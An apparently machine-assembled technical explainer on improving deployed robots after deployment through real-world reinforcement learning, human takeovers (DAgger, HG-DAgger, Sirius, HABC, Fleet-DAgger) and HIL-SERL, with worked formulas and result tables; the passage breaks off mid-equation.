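# Real-world reinforcement learning and fleet data for deployed robots

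## Why robots fail after deployment, and how they can keep learning

Real-world reinforcement learning trains robots by trial and error on the physical machine rather than in a simulator. Fleet data is the experience that several robots gather while they work, when all of them run the same control software and send their records to one place. Both are part of a wider effort to keep improving robots after deployment in warehouses, factories, shops and homes. Robots need this further improvement because one that does well in the laboratory often does worse at the customer's site, and because nobody can record in advance every object and situation it will meet there.

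How well today's robots work depends heavily on how much their owners control the surroundings. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence task by task and found that robots that handle objects are used commercially mostly for simple tasks in stable environments. Their clearest example is warehouse picking, which the roboticists they interviewed estimated to be more than 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%. Robots do much worse at multi-step tasks and in changeable places such as homes, and few demonstrations show a robot coping with objects or rooms it was not prepared for.

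### Policies and demonstrations

A robot's policy is a trained model that turns what the robot senses, and its instruction, into movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. One example is π0.7, from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. It joins a Google language model of four billion parameters to an "action expert" of 860 million parameters that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A VLA usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before it queries the policy again.

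Most of the training material consists of demonstrations, in which a person performs the task through the robot while the system records images, joint positions and commands. Developers first pretrain the policy on a large mixture of tasks and robots, then adapt it to one job with further demonstrations of that job, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Post-training is the general word for whatever training follows the pretraining. The aim of imitation fits on one line, which *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) gives in this form:

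$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s) \approx \rho(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the state (the instruction plus what the robot currently senses), *a* is the action, π is the policy, and ρ is the distribution of actions that people chose in that state. The formula doesn't include how the task turned out, and it doesn't specify what to do in states missing from the demonstrations.

Deployed robots encounter many situations that their training data doesn't cover. The largest open collection of robot demonstrations holds only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's series on robotics. Companies have more, and Physical Intelligence pretrains on tens of thousands of hours, but the variety of the world is a harder problem than the amount of data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot, which has to handle different objects in different places in every home.

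The start-up Ultra uses Physical Intelligence's models to run robots that pack online orders in customers' warehouses. Suppose one customer switches to a carton that is two centimetres taller and has stiffer flaps. A human packer would hardly notice, but the robot's policy has learned only from demonstrations with the old carton. Engineers call this gap between the situations a policy was trained on and the situations that arise in use "distribution shift".

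This actually happened to Ultra with a different robot, one that sorted boxes. Co-founder Oliver Ortlieb told a New York panel that two weeks of testing had gone perfectly, Manufacturing Dive reported. But at the customer's site, the suction gripper reached for the first package and "ripped the shipping label clean off". Fresh labels take time to stick, and the labels on the lab's boxes had been there for weeks. On the same panel, Josh Merel of Fauna Robotics described a policy for getting a robot up off the ground that worked on most floors but had trouble on one office's rough, high-friction carpet. Fauna had trained that policy with reinforcement learning, but trial and error prepares a robot only for the conditions in which the trials took place.

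### How a small error grows

When the robot packs the taller carton, the gripper comes down along the path that suited the old box, and the item catches on a flap and tilts. The demonstrators were skilled packers, so no recording shows a tilted item resting on a half-open flap. The policy still outputs an action, but it is now more likely to be a poor one. The arm presses down, the carton slides sideways, and the next camera image resembles the training data even less.

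Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explained that after one mistake, a learner imitating an expert may see completely different observations from those the expert saw, and its errors compound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an "inability to get back on track", with a loss in performance that in the worst case grows as the square of the task's length.

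A robot's mistakes matter more because one can lead to another. If packing an order took ten movements, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 90% of orders would come out right. But a slip on the third movement may raise the risk on the fourth to 10% and on the fifth to 40%, unless the policy has learned how to recover. Some tasks leave very little room for recovery. *BEE* (2026) concerns tasks in which a few precise phases determine success and an error of millimetres undoes all the progress before it.

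The remedy is to train on the situations that the policy itself brings about. But the policy's recorded behaviour is full of mistakes, and Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) points out that a policy that copies its past behaviour learns to repeat them. Training therefore needs a way to separate good actions from bad ones. One way is an intervention, in which a person takes over to show the right movement and the corrective actions are recorded. Another is to judge the robot's actions by their outcome.

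### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, from reset to success, failure or time limit. A rollout is the recording of an episode, or of the part in which the policy controlled the robot. The learner receives a reward, a number that measures how well the robot did. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest scheme, in which an episode earns 1 if it ends in success and 0 otherwise.

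Such a sparse reward is of little use to an untrained robot. Understanding AI describes a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Training failed completely when the robot received a reward only for finishing the task. Adding rewards for intermediate steps, such as touching and lifting the hammer, produced an awkward technique after 50 hours of training. When the researchers added 25 human demonstrations, the robot learned in about six hours and hammered better. This is why nearly everyone starts with imitation and switches to reinforcement learning once the policy succeeds at least some of the time.

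The other difficulty is working out which action deserves the credit or the blame. Physical Intelligence's example is an espresso machine. A robot struggles to insert the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, but the actual mistake came earlier, when the gripper took hold of it at a bad angle. A value function helps here. It is a learned estimate of how well an episode will end from the present situation, much as a chess program estimates the chance of winning from the current board. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in the technical paper *π∗0.6*, define it as the expected sum of the rewards still to come:

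$$V(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}\right]$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time *t*, *r* the reward and *T* the end of the episode. If success pays 1 and everything else pays 0, the value is just the probability of success. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would be expected to achieve from the same situation. Amin and colleagues estimate it by looking *N* steps ahead:

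$$A(o_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N})\right] - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the packing robot has a 90% chance of success as it approaches the new carton, and a 60% chance a moment later, after it wedges the item on the flap. It received no reward between those two points, so the advantage of the movement that wedged the item is about −0.3. The learner can rate that movement poorly even if the robot later frees the item and completes the order.

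Unlike a value function, a critic takes a proposed action into account. It estimates how well the episode will end if the robot takes that action now, so it can rank two possible movements before the robot makes either.

The learner draws its training samples from a replay buffer, which stores past experience. The buffer is fixed in offline reinforcement learning, while in online reinforcement learning new experience keeps arriving during training. Many systems train offline first and then online, since offline training uses no robot time and gives the policy a decent start.

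### The deployment loop

Developers already run a simple version of this loop by hand. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a pattern common among the company's partners, who record demonstrations, train a policy on them, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide which demonstrations to record next. The fuller version has five steps, each of which can fail in a different way: the robots act, a person or an automated system judges the outcome, the system stores the experience, the learner updates the policy, and the new policy is sent back to the robots.

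A robot's mistakes have physical consequences. A robot that learns by trying random movements breaks things and uses up working hours, unlike software that can lose a million board games without damaging anything. *BEE* treats free exploration on real robots as impractical, and human corrections as indispensable for that reason. Network connections can also cause problems. Most early users of Physical Intelligence's service ran their policies on remote servers, and some had trouble with the connection.

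Judging the outcome of an episode is often difficult. Suppose a camera confirms that the carton is closed and on the conveyor, so the episode gets a reward of 1. If the gripper tore the shipping label along the way, that reward is wrong, and training will make the robot more likely to repeat the grip that tore it. Amin and colleagues label every episode with its outcome, and they acknowledge that real-world reward signals can be ambiguous.

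A large store of experience can still contain little of what a robot needs to learn. Wang and colleagues note that any single robot encounters only a small part of the situations that arise across a fleet, meaning several robots that run copies of one shared policy and send their experience to one learner. The more sceptical essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that a robot must already succeed most of the time before anyone will deploy it, so it seldom meets anything new, and that a single encounter with a new failure is not enough to explore it well. Deepak Pathak, the head of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that there is also a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots have to do useful work before they can produce good data, but it takes data to make them useful.

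Training on an operator's corrections can teach a robot the wrong lesson. If an operator rescues a tall carton ten times, the recorded movements don't show whether the trouble was the carton's height, its stiff flaps or its position on the table, as *OopsieRecover* (2026) observes. Methods that treat corrections as extra examples to imitate generalise only if people supply enough of them in similar states. Wang and colleagues warn that when reinforcement learning moves from a fixed dataset to live experience, a critic trained offline can be too conservative and poorly calibrated for the online training that follows.

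The last step is to send the updated policy back to the robots, and speed matters. Wang and colleagues criticise methods that collect data, train and redeploy in separate rounds, because the robots keep working with the old policy in the meantime. Fast redeployment is also risky. Every robot in the fleet receives the same update, so a harmful change affects them all, and a policy that behaves differently will lead the robots into situations that nobody has yet tested.

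### Counting failures instead of successes

Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 99% eliminates nine in ten failures, and raising it to 99.9% eliminates nine in ten of the rest, even though the second gain is less than one percentage point. A warehouse that packs 1,000 orders a day would have 100 failed orders a day at 90%, ten at 99% and one at 99.9%, and that number determines how many people have to stand by.

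The choice of measure can change the impression a result makes. In September 2026 the company Figure tested its humanoid robot in 30 homes where it had collected no data, on tidying, towel folding and bed making. Pretraining on a large record of human behaviour raised whole-task success from 9% to 56%, which Figure described as a more than sixfold improvement. Failures fell from 91% to 44%, so roughly half of them remained. (These are company figures without peer review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions.)

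*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* estimates that most useful work requires a success rate somewhere between 97% and 99.9%, or higher. As an example of real progress, it cites a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. The robot's success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, which cut failures by about four fifths. Amin and colleagues report that their method roughly halves the failure rate on some of their hardest tasks. That is a real gain, but a robot that fails one time in ten needs more than three such halvings to reach one in a hundred. Each improvement also leaves fewer failures to learn from, since the packing robot fails once in a hundred orders at 99% success but only once in a thousand at 99.9%.

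Autonomy figures measure how much human help a robot needed, so they should be read separately from success rates. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes Ultra's report that a robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the model had trouble. If the percentage refers to time, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, though the customer may still have received every order correctly packed.

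### Undone tasks and dangerous failures

A failure rate counts minor and dangerous failures together. An order left half packed causes a delay of a few minutes, while a dangerous failure injures someone or causes serious damage, as when the arm swings into a worker reaching for the same carton. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that in Figure's test, any human intervention for safety counted as a failed run, as did folding a towel too slowly. This rule for scoring success is strict and sensible, but we can't tell from the 44% how many of the failures could have hurt anyone.

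*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, sorts episodes into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), failed runs broke a safety rule far more often than successful ones, which gives some reason to hope that a more competent robot is also a safer one, although breaking a benchmark rule is much less serious than causing an injury. *SafeStage* (2026) warns that a low violation rate can mislead, since a policy may achieve it by rarely acting or by failing before the risky part of the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* checked for robots that stayed safe by never touching anything and found very few.

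A robot that learns from task success can learn unsafe behaviour. Suppose its arm cuts through the space where a colleague's hand was a second earlier, and the order still goes out. If the reward depends only on the finished order, the episode gets a reward of 1 and the robot learns to repeat it. Imitation learning does not prevent this either. *Intervention-Robust VLA* notes that even a well-trained VLA cannot guarantee safe execution, because training on demonstrations does not explicitly enforce safety. Training on task success corrects dangerous behaviour only when that behaviour also spoils the task, or when a person notices it and steps in.

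Wang and colleagues write that updating a policy during deployment lets new experience "quickly" correct distribution shifts that hurt performance. Optimists about deployed robots extend this argument to safety. They expect robots to encounter failures early and in mild forms, and the whole fleet to train on each one, so that feedback from deployment corrects failures before they become dangerous.

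## Learning from human takeovers

Developers can train a policy on the situations it creates by letting it run and having an expert supply the right actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell describe this procedure, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Most methods that learn from human takeovers are variations on it.

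### DAgger and its guarantee

DAgger starts with imitation. An expert performs the task, and the learner trains a policy on those demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. If a packing robot has tilted an item against a carton flap, for example, the label might be "lift". The learner adds the labelled states to the existing data, trains a new policy on all of it, and runs that policy next. After several rounds, the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

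Ross, Gordon and Bagnell compared plain imitation with DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With plain imitation, more demonstration laps brought no improvement, because a good driver's laps all look alike and none shows how to recover. After five rounds of DAgger, each using one lap of new data, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 rounds it never fell.

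They also proved a bound on the damage. Let *J*(π) be the expected total cost of a task of *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert's policy. If a policy trained by plain imitation disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step on the *expert's* states, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

If ε is instead the error rate on the states that the policy *itself* reaches, then

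$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost when the expert acts from then on. DAgger finds a policy of this second kind, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, which large neural networks generally don't have, so for today's robots the result is a guide and not a guarantee.

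With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, the first bound allows an extra cost of 1,000, which is the maximum possible, so the bound is uninformative. With *u* = 1, the second allows an extra cost of 1. The gap is smaller in a concrete case, but still large. If the first mistake spoils every later step, about 368 of the 1,000 steps will be bad on average, compared with one if each mistake affects only its own step.

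For safety, the size of *u* matters most. It stays small when the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake. When one mistake can ruin everything after it, *u* is of the order of *T*, and the second bound returns to 1,000. In the racing game, the kart returned to the middle of the track after every fall, so no fall was final. But if a robot crushes a worker's hand, no later action can undo the injury. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the failures one would most like to rule out, yet DAgger collects its data by letting an unfinished policy make mistakes.

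### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger is also awkward for human experts. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) pointed out that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, but in DAgger a half-trained policy drives the car and the expert's commands take effect only some of the time or not at all. Drivers perceive this as control lag and change how they steer, which spoils the labels.

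In Kelly and colleagues' "human-gated" version of DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the actions from the takeover go into the dataset. On a real car weaving between simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and one road departure, and plain imitation had one collision and six departures. They caution that they had too little driving data for statistical significance.

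*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the same recipe by comparing the effects of 100 corrected episodes and 100 extra demonstrations. Operators held a pair of control arms that followed the policy's movements, so they could take over smoothly by touching a grip. Across eight tasks, four of them long household jobs for a wheeled two-armed robot, the extra demonstrations raised success by an average of 32.7 percentage points, and the corrections by 68.3. In a simulated fridge-opening task, more demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90%. The time people spent in control per episode fell by 72% over four rounds.

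These are large gains on hard tasks, although each real-robot score comes from 25 trials. On the breakfast task, the policy improved from 1 success in 25 to 24 in 25, but the latter score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to 99%. A warehouse might use a robot at the top of that range, but one at the bottom would need a person to supervise it.

In the human-gated method, the person can correct a bad action only if they notice it, whereas DAgger's expert labels every state the policy reaches. Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to unsafe situations.

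### The seconds before a takeover

A takeover also contains information about what came before it. The operator stepped in because the robot seemed about to fail, so its last few actions were probably bad ones. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius around this observation. It sorts all recorded actions into four classes: demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions from just before a takeover. Each sample then counts in training according to the weight

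$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where *P*(*c*) is the share of class *c* in the data and *P\**(*c*) is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set the takeover share to one half and the pre-takeover share to zero, kept the demonstrations at their true share, and gave the remainder to ordinary robot actions. Suppose the record consists of 10% demonstrations, 5% takeovers, 5% pre-takeover actions and 80% ordinary robot actions. Each takeover action then counts ten times, each demonstration once and each ordinary robot action half, while the learner ignores the pre-takeover actions.

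Sirius's pre-takeover class covers 15 actions, or about two seconds, because its operator took that long to react. Treating those actions like any others made the policy worse. Sirius improved success over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware, with 32 trials per real-robot score. However, its weighting scheme doesn't always help. In a simulated comparison by Ai and colleagues, plain HG-DAgger outperformed Sirius on both tasks.

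Two seconds is one person's average, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that with a single operator per task, their results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, list several reasons why people react late. They get distracted. Some errors are too small to see until they have built up. And as the policy improves, people trust it to recover from minor slips, so they wait longer, and lose time if the recovery fails. Zhu and colleagues model a takeover as the moment *t* when the errors over the last *w* steps exceed the person's tolerance α:

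$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

Here *c\** is the cost the expert privately assigns to each action. If a drifting car adds 0.1 to the accumulated cost at each step, a person with a tolerance of 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, and a person with a tolerance of 2 takes over at the twenty-first.

A late takeover shows the policy how to recover from a mistake, but may not teach it to avoid the mistake. If the driver grabs the wheel just before the car would hit a tree, the policy learns to avoid a tree at the last moment, but it may not learn to stay on the road. Similarly, an operator who takes over a packing robot once the item is wedged shows it how to free the item, but not how to prevent the wedging by approaching the taller carton from higher up. Deleting the two seconds before the takeover doesn't solve this, because it removes the bad approach from the data without supplying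 a good one.

Zhu and colleagues therefore have the expert report roughly how late each takeover was. The learner compares stretches that led to a takeover with stretches that didn't, infers which actions were undesirable, and trains the policy to avoid them. In simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, this worked better than methods that ignore the delay. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a physical robot with tired operators. More worryingly, in some of their sessions the expert took control too late to prevent the crash. If people relax as a policy improves, they will react most slowly once failures are rare.

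These methods also perform well only when the expert intervenes consistently, according to the driving study *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026). The study treats part of the takeover as bad data because the car is still in a poor position when the person starts correcting it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that collecting more corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

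### Who gets the credit for a rescued episode

Takeovers complicate any method that learns from outcomes. Suppose the packing robot wedges an item, an operator frees it, and the robot then closes the carton. The episode succeeds and earns a reward of 1. A learner that credits the whole episode will reinforce the movement that wedged the item. It will also penalize the operator's good correction if the episode later fails for another reason. Liu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. A person rescued every episode that went wrong, so their deployment data contained only successes, and the offline reinforcement learning method they tested had difficulty learning useful values from it.

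*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang et al., 2026) addresses this with HABC, a method that divides each episode by who was in control. HABC assigns credit or blame for the outcome to the whole episode if nobody intervened, and otherwise only to the stretch after the last takeover, when the current policy was running on its own again. The policy still imitates the human corrections, but they get no credit or blame for how the episode ended.

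From these labels HABC learns two estimates. One is the probability $p_v$ that the task will still succeed from the present state. The other is the number of steps left until success, which it learns from successful stretches only. Each action in a successful stretch of policy control then gets the training weight

$$g_t = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p_v)\,A_v + p_v\,A_e\big)$$

$A_v$ is the change in the log-odds of success over that action. $A_e$ is positive if the action brought the end of the task closer by more than one step, and negative if it wasted time. The weight depends mostly on whether the action makes success more likely when success is in doubt, and mostly on speed when success is nearly certain. For example, an action that raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% without gaining or losing time gets a weight of about 1.46, and one that lowers it from 50% to 27% gets about 0.54. Actions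 from failed stretches get a weight of zero, but the failures are still used to train the estimate of success.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot running π0.5. They started each task with 200 demonstrations and then collected rounds of 100 episodes. An operator rescued about half of the episodes that were failing. Each score comes from 50 trials.

| Task | SFT alone | HABC after the first phase | HABC, best later version |
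|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a soft pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Put three items in a pouch and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

Failures fell from 64% to 8% on the marker task, but only from 88% to 62% on the drawstring task. The middle column is the fairer comparison with rival methods because all the online methods had the same training budget at that point. HABC led on all three tasks in that column. The last column reflects further rounds of data, and picking the best of several versions inflates the score somewhat. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the credit rule, since the closest comparison changed both the rule and the weighting formula.

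One competing method, trained on an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections, did worse than SFT alone on two of the three tasks. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the mix, which weighted training towards the awkward states in which people had intervened. Sirius had worked best with the same 50% share of takeover data, but the other half of its data also included the robot's own ordinary actions. Training on corrections seems to require plenty of data from normal operation as well.

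HABC needs an accurate log of when each takeover began and ended, and Fang and colleagues have tried it only on one task at a time. Operators who take over late are also still a problem. HABC doesn't wrongly credit the movement that wedged the item, but it gives that movement no outcome label because it came before the takeover, so that episode doesn't teach the robot that the movement was a mistake.

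### A few people and many robots

Learning from takeovers requires someone to watch the robots, but people tire and can't follow dozens of robots at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to divide a few supervisors among a large fleet. At every step, the system gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays for a minimum time to avoid constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

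Their preferred rule prioritizes robots that have stopped in a fault state, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at high risk of a fault. At the very start, however, it leaves the stopped robots idle so that people can spend their time teaching instead of resetting machines that will soon fail again.

To compare such rules, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_t r_t}{1+\sum_t h_t}\right]$$

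*M* is the number of people, *N* the number of robots, $r_t$ the reward that the whole fleet earns at step *t*, and $h_t$ the number of robots receiving help at that step. Suppose ten people look after 100 robots, which complete 500 tasks with 49 units of human time. The return is 0.1 × 500 / (1 + 49) = 1. If the fleet completes the same tasks with 24 units, the return doubles to 2.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the supervisors were computer programs, and the advantage was small in a physical test with four robot arms and two people. Hoque and colleagues suggest one reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good ways to push a block, so the policy looks uncertain even when it needs no help.

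The trained policies also differed less than the headline figure suggests. When Hoque and colleagues ran them without further teaching, the preferred rule's policies beat those from random allocation on two walking tasks, though only narrowly on one. Random allocation did better on a robot-hand task, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. But the preferred rule led to fewer faults on all three tasks, with 64 against 232 on the four-legged robot.

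In the walking tasks, 100 robots failed faster than one supervisor could reset them, but going from 25 supervisors to 50 made almost no difference. Ten supervisors gave the most benefit for the effort.

A fleet can achieve a high return on human effort and still be unsafe, because the measure counts completed tasks and has no separate term for harm. The priority order has a similar weakness, since it ranks a robot that has already stopped, and is usually harmless, ahead of one that may be about to hit something. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical fleet might aim to minimise faults instead. They also assume that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly, which is hard to reconcile with a two-second reaction time for someone watching a single arm.

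Automatic alarms can reduce how much people have to watch the robots. *ARMADA* (2025) combines failure detection with human control of several robots. Over three evaluation rounds, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more help at the start. A successor to Sirius, described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), retrains its anomaly predictors after each round on records of when people intervened.

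Kelly and colleagues had already tried something similar. They trained several networks side by side, used the disagreement among them as a measure of "doubt", and set the danger threshold at the average doubt during the most recent takeovers. In simulation, cars that started with doubt above the threshold collided about 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it, so doubt does help predict collisions. But if the operators reacted two seconds late, the threshold reflects the policy's doubt two seconds after the trouble began, and an alarm based on it is likely to go off late too.

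## Reinforcement learning for one precise skill

A robot that imitates an operator's corrections is unlikely to become much better or faster than the operator. Reinforcement learning can improve it further, because the robot keeps any movement that leads to success, including movements nobody showed it. The obstacle has been training time, because an untrained robot rarely earns a reward on a precise task.

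In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) cut training on a physical robot arm to an average of 25 to 50 minutes per policy. The arm learned to insert a circuit-board part, route a cable and move an object between bins. The researchers combined existing algorithms with demonstrations and careful engineering rather than inventing a new algorithm. Several of them then added human takeovers in a successor, HIL-SERL. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of HIL-SERL on tasks from computer assembly to flipping an object in a pan. *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025.

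### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

One of the tasks is to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The developers first choose the cameras, usually ones on the robot's wrist, and crop the images to the area around the slot. An operator then steers the arm with a 3D mouse to record about 200 examples of a correctly inserted card and 1,000 examples without one, which takes around five minutes. The developers use these to train a success classifier, a small network that detects from the camera images whether the card is in. The network's output is the reward. The classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate on test images.

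Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which are stored in their own replay buffer. A second buffer stores all the data collected once the robot starts to practise. Each training batch draws half its samples from each buffer, so thousands of clumsy attempts don't outnumber the few good examples in the batch. The robot chooses an action ten times a second, while a separate process updates the networks and periodically sends the robot a new policy.

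During practice, the operator watches and takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. Data from the takeover goes into both buffers, while data from the robot's own actions goes only into the second. Operators stepped in often at first, then gradually less, and by the end of training the share of time under human control had fallen to zero.

The critic learns from both buffers. It can do so because the method is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from an action no matter who or what chose it. Training adjusts the critic to make this error as small as possible:

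$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\left[\Big(Q_\phi(s,a) - \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')]\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $Q_\phi(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for taking action *a* in state *s*, with adjustable parameters φ. The reward is *r*, the next state is *s′*, and *a′* is the action the current policy $\pi_\theta$ would choose there. $Q_{\bar\phi}$ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

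Suppose the critic rates a movement at 0.5, but the movement brings the card to a state where it rates the policy's next action at 0.8. That step earns no reward, and γ is 0.97 on this task, so the target is 0.97 × 0.8, or about 0.78. The update raises the estimate from 0.5 towards that target. Over many samples, credit for the final push spreads back to the approach that made it possible. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a small bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring.

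The discount also makes a faster success worth more. The HIL-SERL policy took an average of 4.8 seconds to insert the card, and the imitation-learned policy it was compared with took 8.3 seconds. At ten actions a second, a success 4.8 seconds away is worth about 0.23, and one 8.3 seconds away is worth about 0.08.

Rescued episodes can mislead this critic too. The formula offers some protection because the target depends on what the policy would do next, not on what the operator did. But early in training the critic has little other data to learn from, and Luo and colleagues warn that long takeovers that finish the task lead it to overestimate values, which can make training unstable. They advise operators to make short, specific corrections and let the robot explore in between.

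Exploration could also break things. On most tasks, a low-level controller pulled the arm towards each target position like a spring, and the developers capped how far away that target could be. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a cap of one centimetre, for example, the spring force could not exceed 10 newtons. They set the cap before training, and it held however bad the policy was. The reward measured little beyond task success, so the robots' safety during practice depended on the controller and the operator.

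### A hundred successes in a hundred trials

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial on the 12 skills that Luo and colleagues tested 100 times each. Most of these skills took 1 to 2.5 hours to train. The arms also assembled a whole IKEA shelf in ten out of ten attempts by running three of the learned policies in sequence, while the imitation policies succeeded once. The table shows six of the skills and how much the arm's starting position varied.

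| Skill | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL | Variation in starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 4 cm, 6° |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 2 cm, 10° |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 4 cm, 10° |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 2 cm |
| Thread a timing belt over two pulleys | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 2 cm |
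| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | none |

The imitation policies averaged 49.7%. For ten of the 12 skills, they were trained with HG-DAgger, the human-gated method described earlier, using the same number of episodes and a similar amount of correction. This makes the comparison a fair test of what reinforcement learning adds to the same human effort. Takeovers were impractical for the other two skills, so those policies imitated 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for pan flipping. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

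The robot still needed human help. Luo and colleagues tried training it without demonstrations or corrections on three tasks, and it scored 0% on all of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it scored 100% on pan-flipping, 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard panel. Corrections appear to matter most on tasks that require constant small adjustments.

To explain this reliability, Luo and colleagues mapped where the gripper went while the robot learned to insert the memory card. The gripper's paths gradually formed a funnel, wide at the start and narrow at the slot, as the policy learned to steer back from small deviations. The paths under HG-DAgger were more scattered. The robot could also recover from larger disturbances. When someone forced a gripper open during a task, the robot picked the part up again and carried on.

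A robot that succeeds in every trial may still fail some of the time. For example, a robot with a 3% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure.

### Adding a small learner to a large policy

HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch for each task, reusing only general-purpose image features from an existing network. A VLA already has broad skills, but its billions of parameters are far too many to update efficiently within a few hours of practice. A newer approach freezes the VLA and trains a small network to adjust its actions. Physical Intelligence's version is called RLT, short for "RL token". *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests it on four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger.

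The RL token is a compressed summary of what the VLA has extracted from the camera images. The VLA represents a scene as a long series of vectors, which is too much information for a small network to learn from in a few hundred attempts. Xu and colleagues train an encoder to compress these vectors into one, the token, and a decoder to reconstruct the originals from it. Accurate reconstruction requires the encoder to keep the information that matters. They use one to ten hours of demonstrations of the task for this training and for fine-tuning the VLA. The VLA and the encoder then stay fixed.

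During practice, the VLA proposes an action chunk. A small policy network, the "actor", receives the proposal together with the token and the robot's joint or gripper readings, and outputs its own version of the next ten actions, a fifth of a second of movement. It learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-Q_\psi(x, a_{1:C}) + \beta\,\lVert a_{1:C} - \tilde a_{1:C}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

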